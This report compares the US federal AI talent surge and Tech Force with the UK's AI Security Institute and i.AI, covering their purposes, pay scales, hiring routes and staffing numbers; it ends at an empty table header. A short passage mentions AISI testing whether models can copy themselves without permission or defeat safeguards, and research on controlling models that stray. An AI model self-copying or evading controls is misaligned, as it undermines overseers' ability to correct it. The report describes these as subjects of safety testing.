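# The US federal AI talent surge and UK government AI recruitment compared

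## What each government wanted to hire people for

The AI talent surge was a US federal drive to hire people who could build, buy, regulate or study artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden began it on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, a directive on AI policy, and its recruits went to many agencies and many kinds of job. The British government recruited AI specialists in the same months but placed them in two small central units, each with one task. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) builds AI tools for the public sector.

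Both governments thought they employed too few people who understood AI. The British argument was mostly about independence. Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that a government cannot leave companies developing advanced AI to assess the risks of their own products. American officials talked more about gaps inside agencies. When the White House group in charge of the surge surveyed federal employees in early 2024, more than half of respondents said their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or procure AI. Only 161 people at 36 agencies replied, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

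### The American surge

Section 10.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, sets out the surge. Biden gave two White House offices 45 days to work out which missions most needed AI talent, which kinds of talent to recruit first and which hiring routes were fastest. His deputy chief of staff for policy had the same deadline to convene an AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Its members came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring and pay rules, the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, and the councils of federal personnel chiefs and data officers.

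The task force's duties were to track hiring and report to the president within 180 days, circulate good practice, coordinate the government's existing technology fellowships, and run a forum where AI staff from different agencies could meet. Agencies and fellowship programmes, not the task force, did the hiring. The order brought no new money, since only Congress can appropriate it, and the task force's first recommendation to Biden was that Congress should pay for more AI staff.

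That recommendation appears in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's April 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, which also sets out three purposes for the surge. The first was using AI in government, with recruits assessing, piloting and launching applications in public services. The second was regulatory and policy capacity, which meant hiring people with enough technical knowledge to write and enforce AI rules, including specialists in "trust and safety", who work to keep abuse off online platforms. The third was research and development, for which the government wanted people to build and invest in research infrastructure and to oversee federally funded work on the next generation of AI systems.

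Piloting a chatbot for a benefits office, drafting a rule on algorithmic discrimination, and deciding which university gets computing time are very different jobs that require different skills. The task force did not rank the purposes or set a hiring target for each, so it is hard to tell whether the surge met any one of them.

Recruits came in by four routes:

- **U.S. Digital Service.** This unit of the Executive Office of the President hired senior technologists to repair and modernise public-facing services. It sent them to work with agencies: they helped the Department of Veterans Affairs with AI hiring, the Social Security Administration with bringing AI into its operations, and the Department of Homeland Security with three pilots of generative AI.
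- **Presidential Innovation Fellows.** The General Services Administration recruited experienced technology leaders and placed each in an agency for a year as a senior adviser.
- **U.S. Digital Corps.** The same administration took on data scientists, AI professionals and other technologists early in their careers. They served a two-year fellowship that ended in a permanent federal job, an arrangement few other technology fellowships offered.
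- **Agencies' own hiring.** Departments recruited directly for whatever they needed. The best-known case is the AI Corps at Homeland Security, a planned team of 50 modelled on the Digital Service. The Performance.gov Team (2024), in *Hiring Tech Talent to Promote Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, listed its fields of work as fentanyl smuggling, child sexual exploitation, immigration services, travel security, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

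The first three routes existed before the order and were never purely AI programmes. Biden told them to recruit faster and to look for AI skills. Of the 3,109 new applicants the Digital Service drew during the surge, 507 (about one in six) had what the AI and Tech Talent Task Force called AI or AI-enabling expertise.

### What counted as an AI job

The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, a broad category whose definition it took from a March 2024 memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The definition covers anyone whose position and major duties make contributions "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". That includes data scientists and software engineers who build and test models, economists and sociologists who study the effects of AI, product managers, programme managers, lawyers,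 privacy and civil rights specialists, and the technical recruiters who hire for these roles.

It makes sense for the definition to include more than engineers. An agency that buys an AI system for deciding benefit claims needs someone to check it for bias and someone to write the contract, and a team of engineers alone would be poorly suited to either task. But the definition depends on how much a person's work matters to an outcome. Agencies judged that for themselves when they reported their numbers, so two departments could have counted the same post differently.

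The General Services Administration expected to hire 114 people through its two fellowship programmes in 2024. It classed 35 of them as AI-specific and 51 as AI-enabling, leaving 28 ordinary technologists. AI-enabling jobs therefore outnumbered AI-specific ones, even though these programmes recruit only technical people. The share of supporting jobs may have been higher among agencies' own hires, which also include lawyers and programme managers, but the task force published no such breakdown for them.

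The label had also changed by November 2024, when OPM (2024) gave the surge's total as a number of "AI Practitioners" without defining the term. It could mean the whole AI and AI-enabling group or only its technical core.

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force left the Defense Department out of its main count and put the military figure in a note beneath its table. The department planned for more than 9,000 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal year 2025, while all the other agencies together planned a little over 500 further hires. Adding the two figures makes the surge almost entirely military. The civilian figure is the one to compare with Britain's two units, since neither belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

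### The British units

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on very broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's first brief covered building and adopting such models in Britain as well as making them safe. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and had turned mainly to the risks of the most capable systems. The institute's *Careers* page dates its launch to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and says it was launched because responsible action on AI required technical expertise "in the heart of government".

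In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This made it less like the American surge, which recruited people specifically to look for algorithmic bias.

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) test new AI models, which companies let them use before public release. They try to establish what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or copy itself without permission, and whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to break them. AISI's *About* page also lists research on whether models behave as their makers intend, how people could keep control of one that does not, and how AI might be used to influence what people think. Engineers write the software that runs the tests,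 and the institute gives some of it away, including a toolkit called Inspect. In October 2026, according to Narayan, its scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other new models. The institute's job board that month included openings for a senior software engineer on chemical and biological risks and for someone to lead work on modelling the risks of AI agents.

i.AI had a plainer purpose. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched it in November 2023 and described the aim as "removing the things that annoy people most in their dealings with officialdom", chiefly the time everything takes. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported the first 30 posts: AI, data and cloud engineers, together with product managers, programme managers and engagement specialists. One of their first tasks was to find out which government systems held data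 in good enough order for AI to use. They were also to build shared infrastructure, so that each service would not have to make its own, and to help train civil servants.

Engineers at i.AI make software with the officials who will use it. One tool, Consult, sorts the replies to a public consultation by theme so that analysts can spend their time interpreting them, as AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)* describes it. Another, Lex, makes legislation, explanatory notes and case law searchable. The team quickly builds a version of an idea, tests it with a department, and then develops it or drops it. Most of the staff came from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* page.

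The unit began jointly in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, and the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street. The Labour government elected in July 2024 transferred it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which already housed AISI (Trendall, 2024, *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff*). In January 2025 it became part of an enlarged Government Digital Service within DSIT.

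In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and separated the two units. AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Government Digital Service moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention i.AI, but Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, treats it as part of the digital service. If she is right, the team that builds AI tools for the civil service is now in a different department from the officials in charge of getting the civil service to use AI. Dunlop calls the whole break-up a mistake.

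### Matching like with like

| Work | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI tools for public services | Digital Service, Innovation Fellows, Digital Corps, agency teams such as the Homeland Security AI Corps | i.AI |
| Testing the most capable models | CAISI | AISI |
| Writing and enforcing rules on AI | Policy and legal staff across agencies | Departments and regulators, outside both units |
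| Funding and overseeing AI research | Research agencies | Mostly outside both units, though AISI awards some grants |

i.AI belongs beside the American digital service programmes, and the Digital Service is the closest of them. Both put experienced technologists from industry to work on public services from a base near the head of government, at least at the start. The match is loose in one respect. i.AI keeps its engineers together and offers departments the tools they make, whereas an Innovation Fellow goes to one agency and advises from inside it.

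AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It too tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them. Model testing was only a small part of the work the surge recruited for.

Comparing the whole surge with AISI alone is therefore misleading. AISI usually gives its size as its more than 100 technical staff, leaving out the policy and operations staff whom an American agency could have counted as AI-enabling. AISI also competes for researchers with frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic), while few labs compete for a programme manager at a benefits agency. That alone would make the pay figures differ, whatever either government did about salaries.

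The comparison also leaves out a good deal of British work. Narayan told Parliament that experts in the Government Cyber Unit had used AI to find and address 1,352 software vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Those experts would easily have met the American definition, but Britain had no surge to count them in, so they appear in neither unit's figures.

### Dates

- **April 2023:** The UK announces the Foundation Model Taskforce.
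- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** The UK launches AISI and i.AI.
- **April 2024:** The task force reports to Biden on the surge.
- **July 2024:** i.AI moves to DSIT.
- **January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, and with it the surge's mandate. Some of its vocabulary survives: in a memo later that year, available from the official archive govinfo, OMB still encourages agencies to develop and retain "AI and AI-enabling talent".
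- **February 2025:** AISI becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **December 2025:** OPM launches the Tech Force, a programme to bring technologists into federal agencies for two years.
- **July 2026:** Burnham abolishes DSIT.

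## What the jobs paid

Both governments pay most office staff by grade, and even the highest ordinary grades pay much less than an experienced AI researcher can earn in industry. Britain paid technical staff in its AI units a large allowance on top of the normal salary. The US kept its pay scale and told agencies to make more use of existing exceptions to it.

### AISI's two-part salary

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay. It arrives with the rest of the salary and staff can spend it as they like, as the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page explains to applicants. The institute recruits at five levels, and the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert from 2025 gave these figures:

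| Level | Total | Base | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the last promotion raises only the allowance, which makes up more than half of the total salary at Level 7.

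Other government technologists usually come under the Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework, which adds a smaller allowance to a civil service grade. The Ministry of Defence, for example, offered a lead technical architect £57,670 plus up to £15,300, in a vacancy listed by the trade body Manchester Digital. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it keeps its posts outside the framework because they need deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) advert applied that reasoning a little loosely, offering the same scale for a job that did not require a machine learning researcher, though candidates had to be fluent in frontier AI.

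The institute's first adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The top of the range had reached £145,000 by 2025, and was the same in August 2026 and in the *Expression of Interest* advert that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had open that November. The Level 7 base rose over this period from £68,770 to £74,605 and then £76,475, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount each time.

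The split affects pensions because the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. On the 2025 figures, the employer's contribution for a Level 7 recruit was about £19,900 (0.2897 × £68,770), or just under 14% of the £145,000 package. It would have been about £42,000 if the whole package had counted. The higher base in November 2026 raised the contribution to about £22,200, and that rise is the only gain a Level 7 recruit would have seen from those increases.

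AISI's senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The best guide to how much more is the pay of senior officials at DSIT, which housed the institute until July 2026. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) put the pay of the government's chief scientific adviser at £205,000 to £210,000. The permanent secretary, the department's top official, was on a full-year rate of £170,000 to £175,000 before any bonus. Directors, two ranks below the permanent secretary, may earn less than AISI's best-paid engineers. DSIT's *Director, Incubator for AI* (2025) advertised a salary of £100,000 to £130,000. These figures suggest that AISI's leaders could earn well over £145,000, but they don't show what any of them is paid.

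### i.AI's two pay scales

i.AI began on ordinary civil service grades. While the unit was still in the Cabinet Office, it offered a lead AI engineer £67,126 to £103,924 at Grade 6, the grade just below the senior civil service. By May 2026 it had copied AISI's levels for this kind of work. The Incubator for AI's *Applied AI Engineer* advert offered Levels 4 to 7, with the same totals of £85,000 to £145,000, on two-year contracts.

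Other technical staff at the Incubator for AI (i.AI) are still paid by grade. In August 2026 its *Principal Full Stack Engineer (Engineering Manager)* post paid £77,425 to £105,460, made up of a Grade 6 salary that varied with location and an allowance of £7,750 to £22,600. Its *Principal Technologist* post paid £74,605 to £90,756. i.AI named no pay framework in the engineering manager advert, but a grade salary with a modest allowance is the usual DDaT pattern. An engineering manager at i.AI can earn almost £40,000 less than the most senior AI engineer.

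### The General Schedule and its ceiling

About 60% of civilian federal employees are on the General Schedule, according to Go Government's *Pay in the Federal Government*. The schedule has 15 grades, GS-1 to GS-15, each with ten steps. New staff usually start at step 1, though an agency can start someone higher for superior qualifications or a special need for them, according to *Understanding compensation and benefits* from GSA's Technology Transformation Services.

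The government then adds locality pay, a percentage that depends on where the job is. In Alaska it is 32.36%. By law the total cannot exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the most senior political appointees. That limit is $197,200 in 2026. The US Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, groups some of its jobs into bands wider than a single grade. Its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) show the top band stopping at the limit. In Alaska, the last two intervals of that band both start and end at $197,200, so moving up from one to the other does not raise pay.

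### The exceptions OPM recommended

Biden's order told OPM to issue guidance on paying AI staff within existing law. Ahuja (2024), in *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*, listed what agencies could already do. Kiran Ahuja was then OPM's director. The main options were:

- Recruitment incentives of up to 25% of basic pay for each year the recruit agrees to stay, for at most four years.
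- Retention incentives of up to 25% of basic pay for someone likely to leave federal service, or 10% for a group. The employee does not need an outside job offer.
- Student loan repayments of up to $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total for each employee.
- Special rates, which are higher pay scales for a whole category of staff whom agencies struggle to recruit or keep.
- Critical position pay, a higher salary for a post that needs an extremely high level of expertise.

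A recruit on $150,000 who agreed to stay two years could receive an incentive of $75,000, and OPM could double the percentage limit to 50% if an agency showed a critical need. But the agency has to pay the incentive from its own budget, and a separate cap on total annual pay can force it to defer part of the payment.

Agencies could use most of these options without asking OPM, but special rates and critical position pay needed its approval. Special rates can be modest in practice. Scott Kupor, OPM's director under Trump, told agencies in *2026 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel* that Trump gave General Schedule staff a 1% rise in January 2026 and asked OPM to consider up to 3.8% in total for some law enforcement staff.

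Agencies rarely used critical position pay, the option that could raise a salary furthest. The law allows 800 such posts across the government. In 2025 OPM had authorised 65, and only 25 people were receiving the higher pay, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). OPM put much of the blame on its own regulations, which required agencies to show "exceptional" or "rare" circumstances to pay the highest rates but defined neither term.

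### What the task force asked Congress to change

In April 2024 the AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded that government cannot match private-sector pay for technical jobs. It backed a bill that OPM had drafted and sent to Congress. The bill would have raised the limits on special rates for cyber, IT and science jobs, on critical position pay and on student loan repayments. It would also have let OPM authorise agencies to decide for themselves when to exceed the normal limits on retention payments, and created new payments for critical skills and for being on call.

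There is no sign that Congress raised these limits. Almost two years after Ahuja's guidance, an OPM associate director under Trump pointed agencies to the existing options in the memo *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (Hinton, 2025). In August 2026, Kupor confirmed that the 800-post cap and the legal tests for critical pay were unchanged in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026).

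The executive branch loosened its own rules instead. Since August 2026 agencies have been able to request critical pay of up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and OPM's director can approve more without going to the president. Trump had already approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts in the White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*. According to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), those posts are for investment specialists, engineers and lawyers working on supply chains such as those for critical minerals. They are not AI jobs, and filling them all would use up half the 800 places. Since agencies had filled few places before, the cap on places was probably less of an obstacle than paperwork and budgets.

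### Tech Force pay

When OPM announced the Tech Force in December 2025, it gave no salary and referred readers to the programme's website. Fortune (2025), citing that website, reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, with most posts at GS-13 and GS-14. Pay would depend on experience and agency, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*. Liji Narayan's *US government launches 2-year Tech Force hiring campaign* (2025), in the trade outlet HR Katha, gave a lower range of $130,000 to $195,000. The $200,000 figure is slightly above the General Schedule ceiling, so it is either rounded up or includes something besides regular salary.

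Agencies must pay the salaries from their own budgets. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, warns that this could delay the programme where money is tight. Recruits from partner companies must take unpaid leave or resign, but OPM expects them to be able to keep shares and options they have yet to receive. Company and government ethics staff may still have to review each case.

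### The two ceilings compared

The New York Times converted £145,000 to about $195,000 in May 2026, which implies a rate of roughly $1.345 to the pound. The table uses that rate for every row, whatever the year, and rounds the converted figures.

| Top salary | Year | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.AI engineering manager | 2026 | £105,460 | $142,000 |
| i.AI director | 2025 | £130,000 | $175,000 |
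| AISI's first adverts | 2023 | £135,000 | $182,000 |
| AISI and i.AI, Level 7 | 2026 | £145,000 | $195,000 |
| General Schedule ceiling | 2026 | £147,000 | $197,200 |
| Tech Force, upper end | 2025 | £149,000 | $200,000 |
| Critical position pay, usual limit | 2026 | £188,000 | $253,100 |
| DSIT's chief scientific adviser | 2025–26 | £210,000 | $282,000 |
| Critical position pay, investment posts | 2026 | £297,000 | $400,000 |

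The two main pay ceilings are about 1% apart, partly because of the exchange rate used. At $1.25 to the pound, the gap would be 8%. AISI's £145,000 ceiling includes its allowance, but a US agency can pay a recruitment incentive on top of a salary at the ceiling, within the annual cap.

AISI also appears to pay more than many ordinary employers of AI staff in London, though the evidence here is only two adverts. Capita, an outsourcing company, offered £65,000 to £75,000 for a London post in *Senior AI Engineer* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered a senior research fellow £70,179 to £76,027. Both salary ranges are below the start of AISI's Level 4 and about half of Level 7.

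American agencies are probably worse placed. In mid-2026 OPM wrote that even $253,100 had not kept pace with private pay for certain exceptional skills. That figure is $56,000 more than the General Schedule allows. OPM was arguing for higher pay, and its example was investment professionals, so the remark is weak evidence about software engineers in general.

Neither government pays close to what the frontier labs pay. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be ten times the institute's top salary. The newspaper didn't break the packages down by job or seniority, so the gap for a junior engineer could be much smaller.

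### Whether mission makes up the difference

Officials and recruiters often say that people will accept less money for work that matters, and there is some evidence for this. The AISI staff who gave up those packages called their time in government a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was heading for $900 billion.

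In the month after Biden's order, AI applications to US federal technology programmes rose by an average of 288% compared with earlier periods, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, although Congress had not raised pay. But the White House was advertising heavily at the time, and applying for a job is a much smaller commitment than accepting one.

AISI also gives staff early access to new models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish their research, all of which are useful to their careers. A recruiter told The Stack in 2023 that the security clearance some public jobs require can raise a person's later salary in industry. Someone who joins for these reasons may be sacrificing pay now but also investing in their career.

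The accounts of people joining for the mission come from those who accepted jobs. Nobody has published how many researchers turned AISI down over money, or how many never applied. The institute's managers do not seem to rely on mission alone, since they more than double the base salary of a Level 7 recruit in 2025. i.AI also moved its AI engineers onto the higher scale, although it had the prime minister's backing and a public purpose from the start.

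## How people were hired and how long it took

The US and British governments both normally fill civil service jobs by open competition, to stop officials from giving them to friends or political allies. This takes time, and both governments made exceptions for AI specialists. The US let every agency choose whether to use faster procedures. Britain allowed AISI to appoint people without the usual fair and open competition, and a regulator checked how it did so.

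### Getting a US federal job

Agencies' adverts often made AI jobs hard to recognise. Michael Boyce, who ran the AI Corps at Homeland Security, complained that agencies used the title "IT specialist", which many AI experts do not understand. His own team's latest advert was for an "artificial intelligence technology expert", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*.

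The White House set up a single web page for AI vacancies and supported online job fairs. More than 800 technologists attended the April 2024 fair, and it led to over 1,700 screening calls, interviews and other contacts, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Some agencies made tentative offers on the spot, but they still had to complete checks before anyone could start.

In ordinary competitive hiring, an agency rates and ranks qualified applicants before choosing one. Veterans' preference, a legal advantage for many former members of the armed forces, also applies at this stage. After Biden's order, OPM gave agencies two ways to avoid the full procedure.

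One was direct hire authority, which lets an agency appoint a qualified candidate without rating and ranking the field, and so without veterans' preference. OPM granted it for AI positions in six job series:

- information technology specialist
- computer scientist
- computer engineer
- management and program analyst
- data scientist
- operations researcher

Lawyers, economists and sociologists were not on the list, although the task force counted them as AI-enabling staff. Homeland Security used direct hire to recruit its AI Corps. Across the government, about 30% of adverts for AI and AI-enabling jobs had used direct hire by April 2024. Some of the rest may also have avoided the slow procedure, because OPM had opened another route.

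US agencies could hire AI staff through the excepted service, which covers federal posts filled outside the standard competition. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) let every agency make temporary appointments of up to four years for critical AI work and adjust the qualifications required. Under this authority, agencies could hire people with the right skills and unusual careers, but could not promise them permanent jobs.

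Citizenship rules also limit who can be hired. An executive order that President Gerald Ford signed in 1976 normally restricts posts in the competitive service to US citizens and nationals. The excepted service has more freedom to hire foreigners, but only citizens can obtain a security clearance, as LawAI points out in a report on mobilising AI experts in a crisis. Many AI experts working in America are not citizens, so they cannot work on classified systems.

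Citizens can also wait a long time for clearance. According to LawAI's report, a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to over a year. Past drug use can disqualify people or deter them from applying. Agencies can issue an interim clearance so that someone can start before the final decision, but they appear to do so unevenly, according to LawAI's analysis of the Tech Force.

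Federal hiring took 87 days on average in August 2026, according to OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*. The government's goal is 80 days, according to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. LawAI's crisis report found that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. That is longer than the average, probably in large part because the report covers outside experts brought in for national security work, who need clearances and often hold company shares that ethics officials must review.

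Human resources offices need to know how to use fast hiring procedures, and hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI candidates quickly. The task force planned a four-month pilot course for hiring staff in the summer of 2024. The council of federal data officers built a library of ready-made job descriptions for AI and data roles.

### Getting a job at AISI

British law requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule. It can allow an exception if the needs of the civil service justify one, or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. Departments made 4,498 appointments under these exceptions in 2024–25, about 7% of the total, according to the commission's annual report.

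AISI went to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024 because it was hiring more slowly than its competitors. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted were used to starting work one week after applying, but the Commission gave no source for this. A week seems optimistic for anyone who has to give notice to a current employer, though an AI company can certainly make an offer within days.

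AISI's high salaries also complicated hiring. The Civil Service Commission must approve in advance any appointment by exception at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (director level), or to a junior post whose salary reaches that band's minimum. An AISI engineer who managed no staff could therefore need the same approval as a director.

The two organisations settled on a "class approval", in which the Commission approves a category of appointments before the department has identified the people, so the department does not have to submit each case. AISI had to meet conditions on the type of role and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. It also had to report regularly on the people it appointed.

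The Commission began with a pilot of a few appointments. It raised the limit as AISI improved its reporting, and later offered the arrangement to other organisations. It regards the scheme as a success, but it helped to design the scheme, and its article quotes AISI's chief technology adviser in support.

Every six months the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, publishes the names of people appointed under class approvals at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold. Its list for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), names 15 people at AISI. They include software engineers, research engineers, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer, all on 24-month temporary appointments. AISI may have made more appointments this way, because the list leaves out people paid below the threshold and names withheld for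 confidentiality.

AISI still tests its candidates thoroughly. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding exercise. Two to four interviews follow, including one with the institute's leaders. Applicants for other jobs usually skip the skills assessments, though some give a presentation or do a take-home task. AISI tells them they do not need to answer in the rigid formats that civil service interviews are known for.

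The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. This is a large advantage over American agencies because many researchers in the field work outside their country of birth. Its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

The level of vetting depends on the job, and some jobs need none. A Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance, the two lower levels, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. AISI can sponsor a visa for a researcher from abroad, but may have to keep that person off its most sensitive work for years.

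AISI's hiring process has up to two assessments and four interviews, so few candidates can have completed it in a week. Class approvals probably made hiring faster than it would have been under the full procedure, but AISI has not published its time to hire, and the Commission does not say how much time the approvals saved.

### i.AI's route and the dispute over its recruitment

i.AI appears to have relied mainly on openly advertised jobs. It began with a public recruitment drive, which Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister heads up AI central government drive* reported at the launch, and it was still advertising openly in July 2026, when it wanted a *Senior Talent Partner* to help with hiring. None of its staff appear on the Commission's list for mid-2025. That is not conclusive, since the list covers only well-paid posts over six months, but there is no sign that i.AI had an arrangement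 like AISI's.

In February 2024 Dowden promised to expand the unit to 70 people. That September it had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff, according to Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, attributed the slow growth partly to a pause in recruitment before the general election. In her written answer, headed *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* and given in October, three months after the vote, she said recruitment would "resume shortly".

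By the start of June 2025, i.AI had 46 employees. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the unit had spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025) summarises the story, which drew on DSIT's reply to a freedom of information request. The department attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment".

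DSIT then rejected the newspaper's account. "We don't recognise these claims about hiring issues," it said, adding that finding the best people can take time. That denial is hard to reconcile with the department's own explanation of the underspend. It is more plausible if DSIT meant that people wanted the jobs, because recently advertised posts had drawn nearly 250 applications, according to someone familiar with the matter. The delay seems to have come between applying and starting work, though the election pause accounts for some of it.

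The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence later grew faster. It reported having about 60 people in mid-2026, and Wani (2026), in *How to build an AI team in government*, gave a similar figure that September. The unit was still about ten people short of a target announced more than two years earlier.

### The Tech Force

OPM designed the Tech Force to spare agencies much of the work that had slowed earlier hiring. OPM would advertise the jobs and test the applicants, then give agencies lists of people they could hire. Kupor wanted a first cohort of 1,000, possibly by the end of March 2026. Agencies would employ the recruits directly, whereas the General Services Administration had employed Digital Corps fellows and sent them to other agencies.

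In pooled hiring, many agencies share one advert and one assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes this approach as sensible but uneven in its results. LawAI cites the Presidential Management Fellows, an earlier programme for people starting government careers, as a discouraging precedent. OPM selected the finalists, and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job.

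Tech Force applicants took a technical test run by an outside company. OPM then reviewed their CVs and interviewed them. Agencies could use Schedule A, a part of the excepted service that does not require the usual rating and ranking, to appoint those who passed. Each agency still had to choose its recruits, carry out background checks and find the money for their salaries.

Most of the problems came after applicants had been tested. By 2 June 2026 OPM had 911 qualified people on its three Tech Force lists: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. In a memo that day, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies to look for delays in arranging interview panels, classifying jobs, confirming funds, starting security checks and preparing for new arrivals, but did not list a shortage of applicants as a problem.

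Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agency personnel offices were not used to hiring from a central list (*Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026). Some were also unsure whether they had to give priority to federal employees who had lost their jobs, which the hiring authority OPM had chosen did not require.

At the end of May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was just reaching background checks after having to overhaul its hiring process, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, praised the candidates and said he would take 50 to 100 of them if he could. He did not blame OPM for the delays, noting that agency personnel offices also had other priorities.

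Applications closed on 2 February and the first recruit started in May, so even the fastest hire took about three months from the deadline. That was no faster than the federal average, despite the central testing and the special hiring authority.

Other officials described similar obstacles. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing people on board took too long even after the Tech Force had found them. In August Pete Waterman, who ran a programme for approving cloud services at the General Services Administration, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. The preference still applies under Schedule A, although the usual ranking does not. Waterman was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post, which may have discouraged other officials from complaining in public.

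Hiring sped up. About 60 people had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the programme would reach its goal. In mid-November it was only halfway to that goal, nearly eight months after the earliest date Kupor had suggested for a full cohort.

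OPM had meanwhile started separate recruitment drives within the programme, including one for NASA and another, called War Force, for the Pentagon (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor planned more for other departments.

The Tech Force also wanted to borrow experienced managers from about 40 partner companies. In late May, only three or four were in the process of joining, and at least 15 others were waiting for a suitable agency.

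### How many people arrived

| Programme | Date | Number | What the number covers | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
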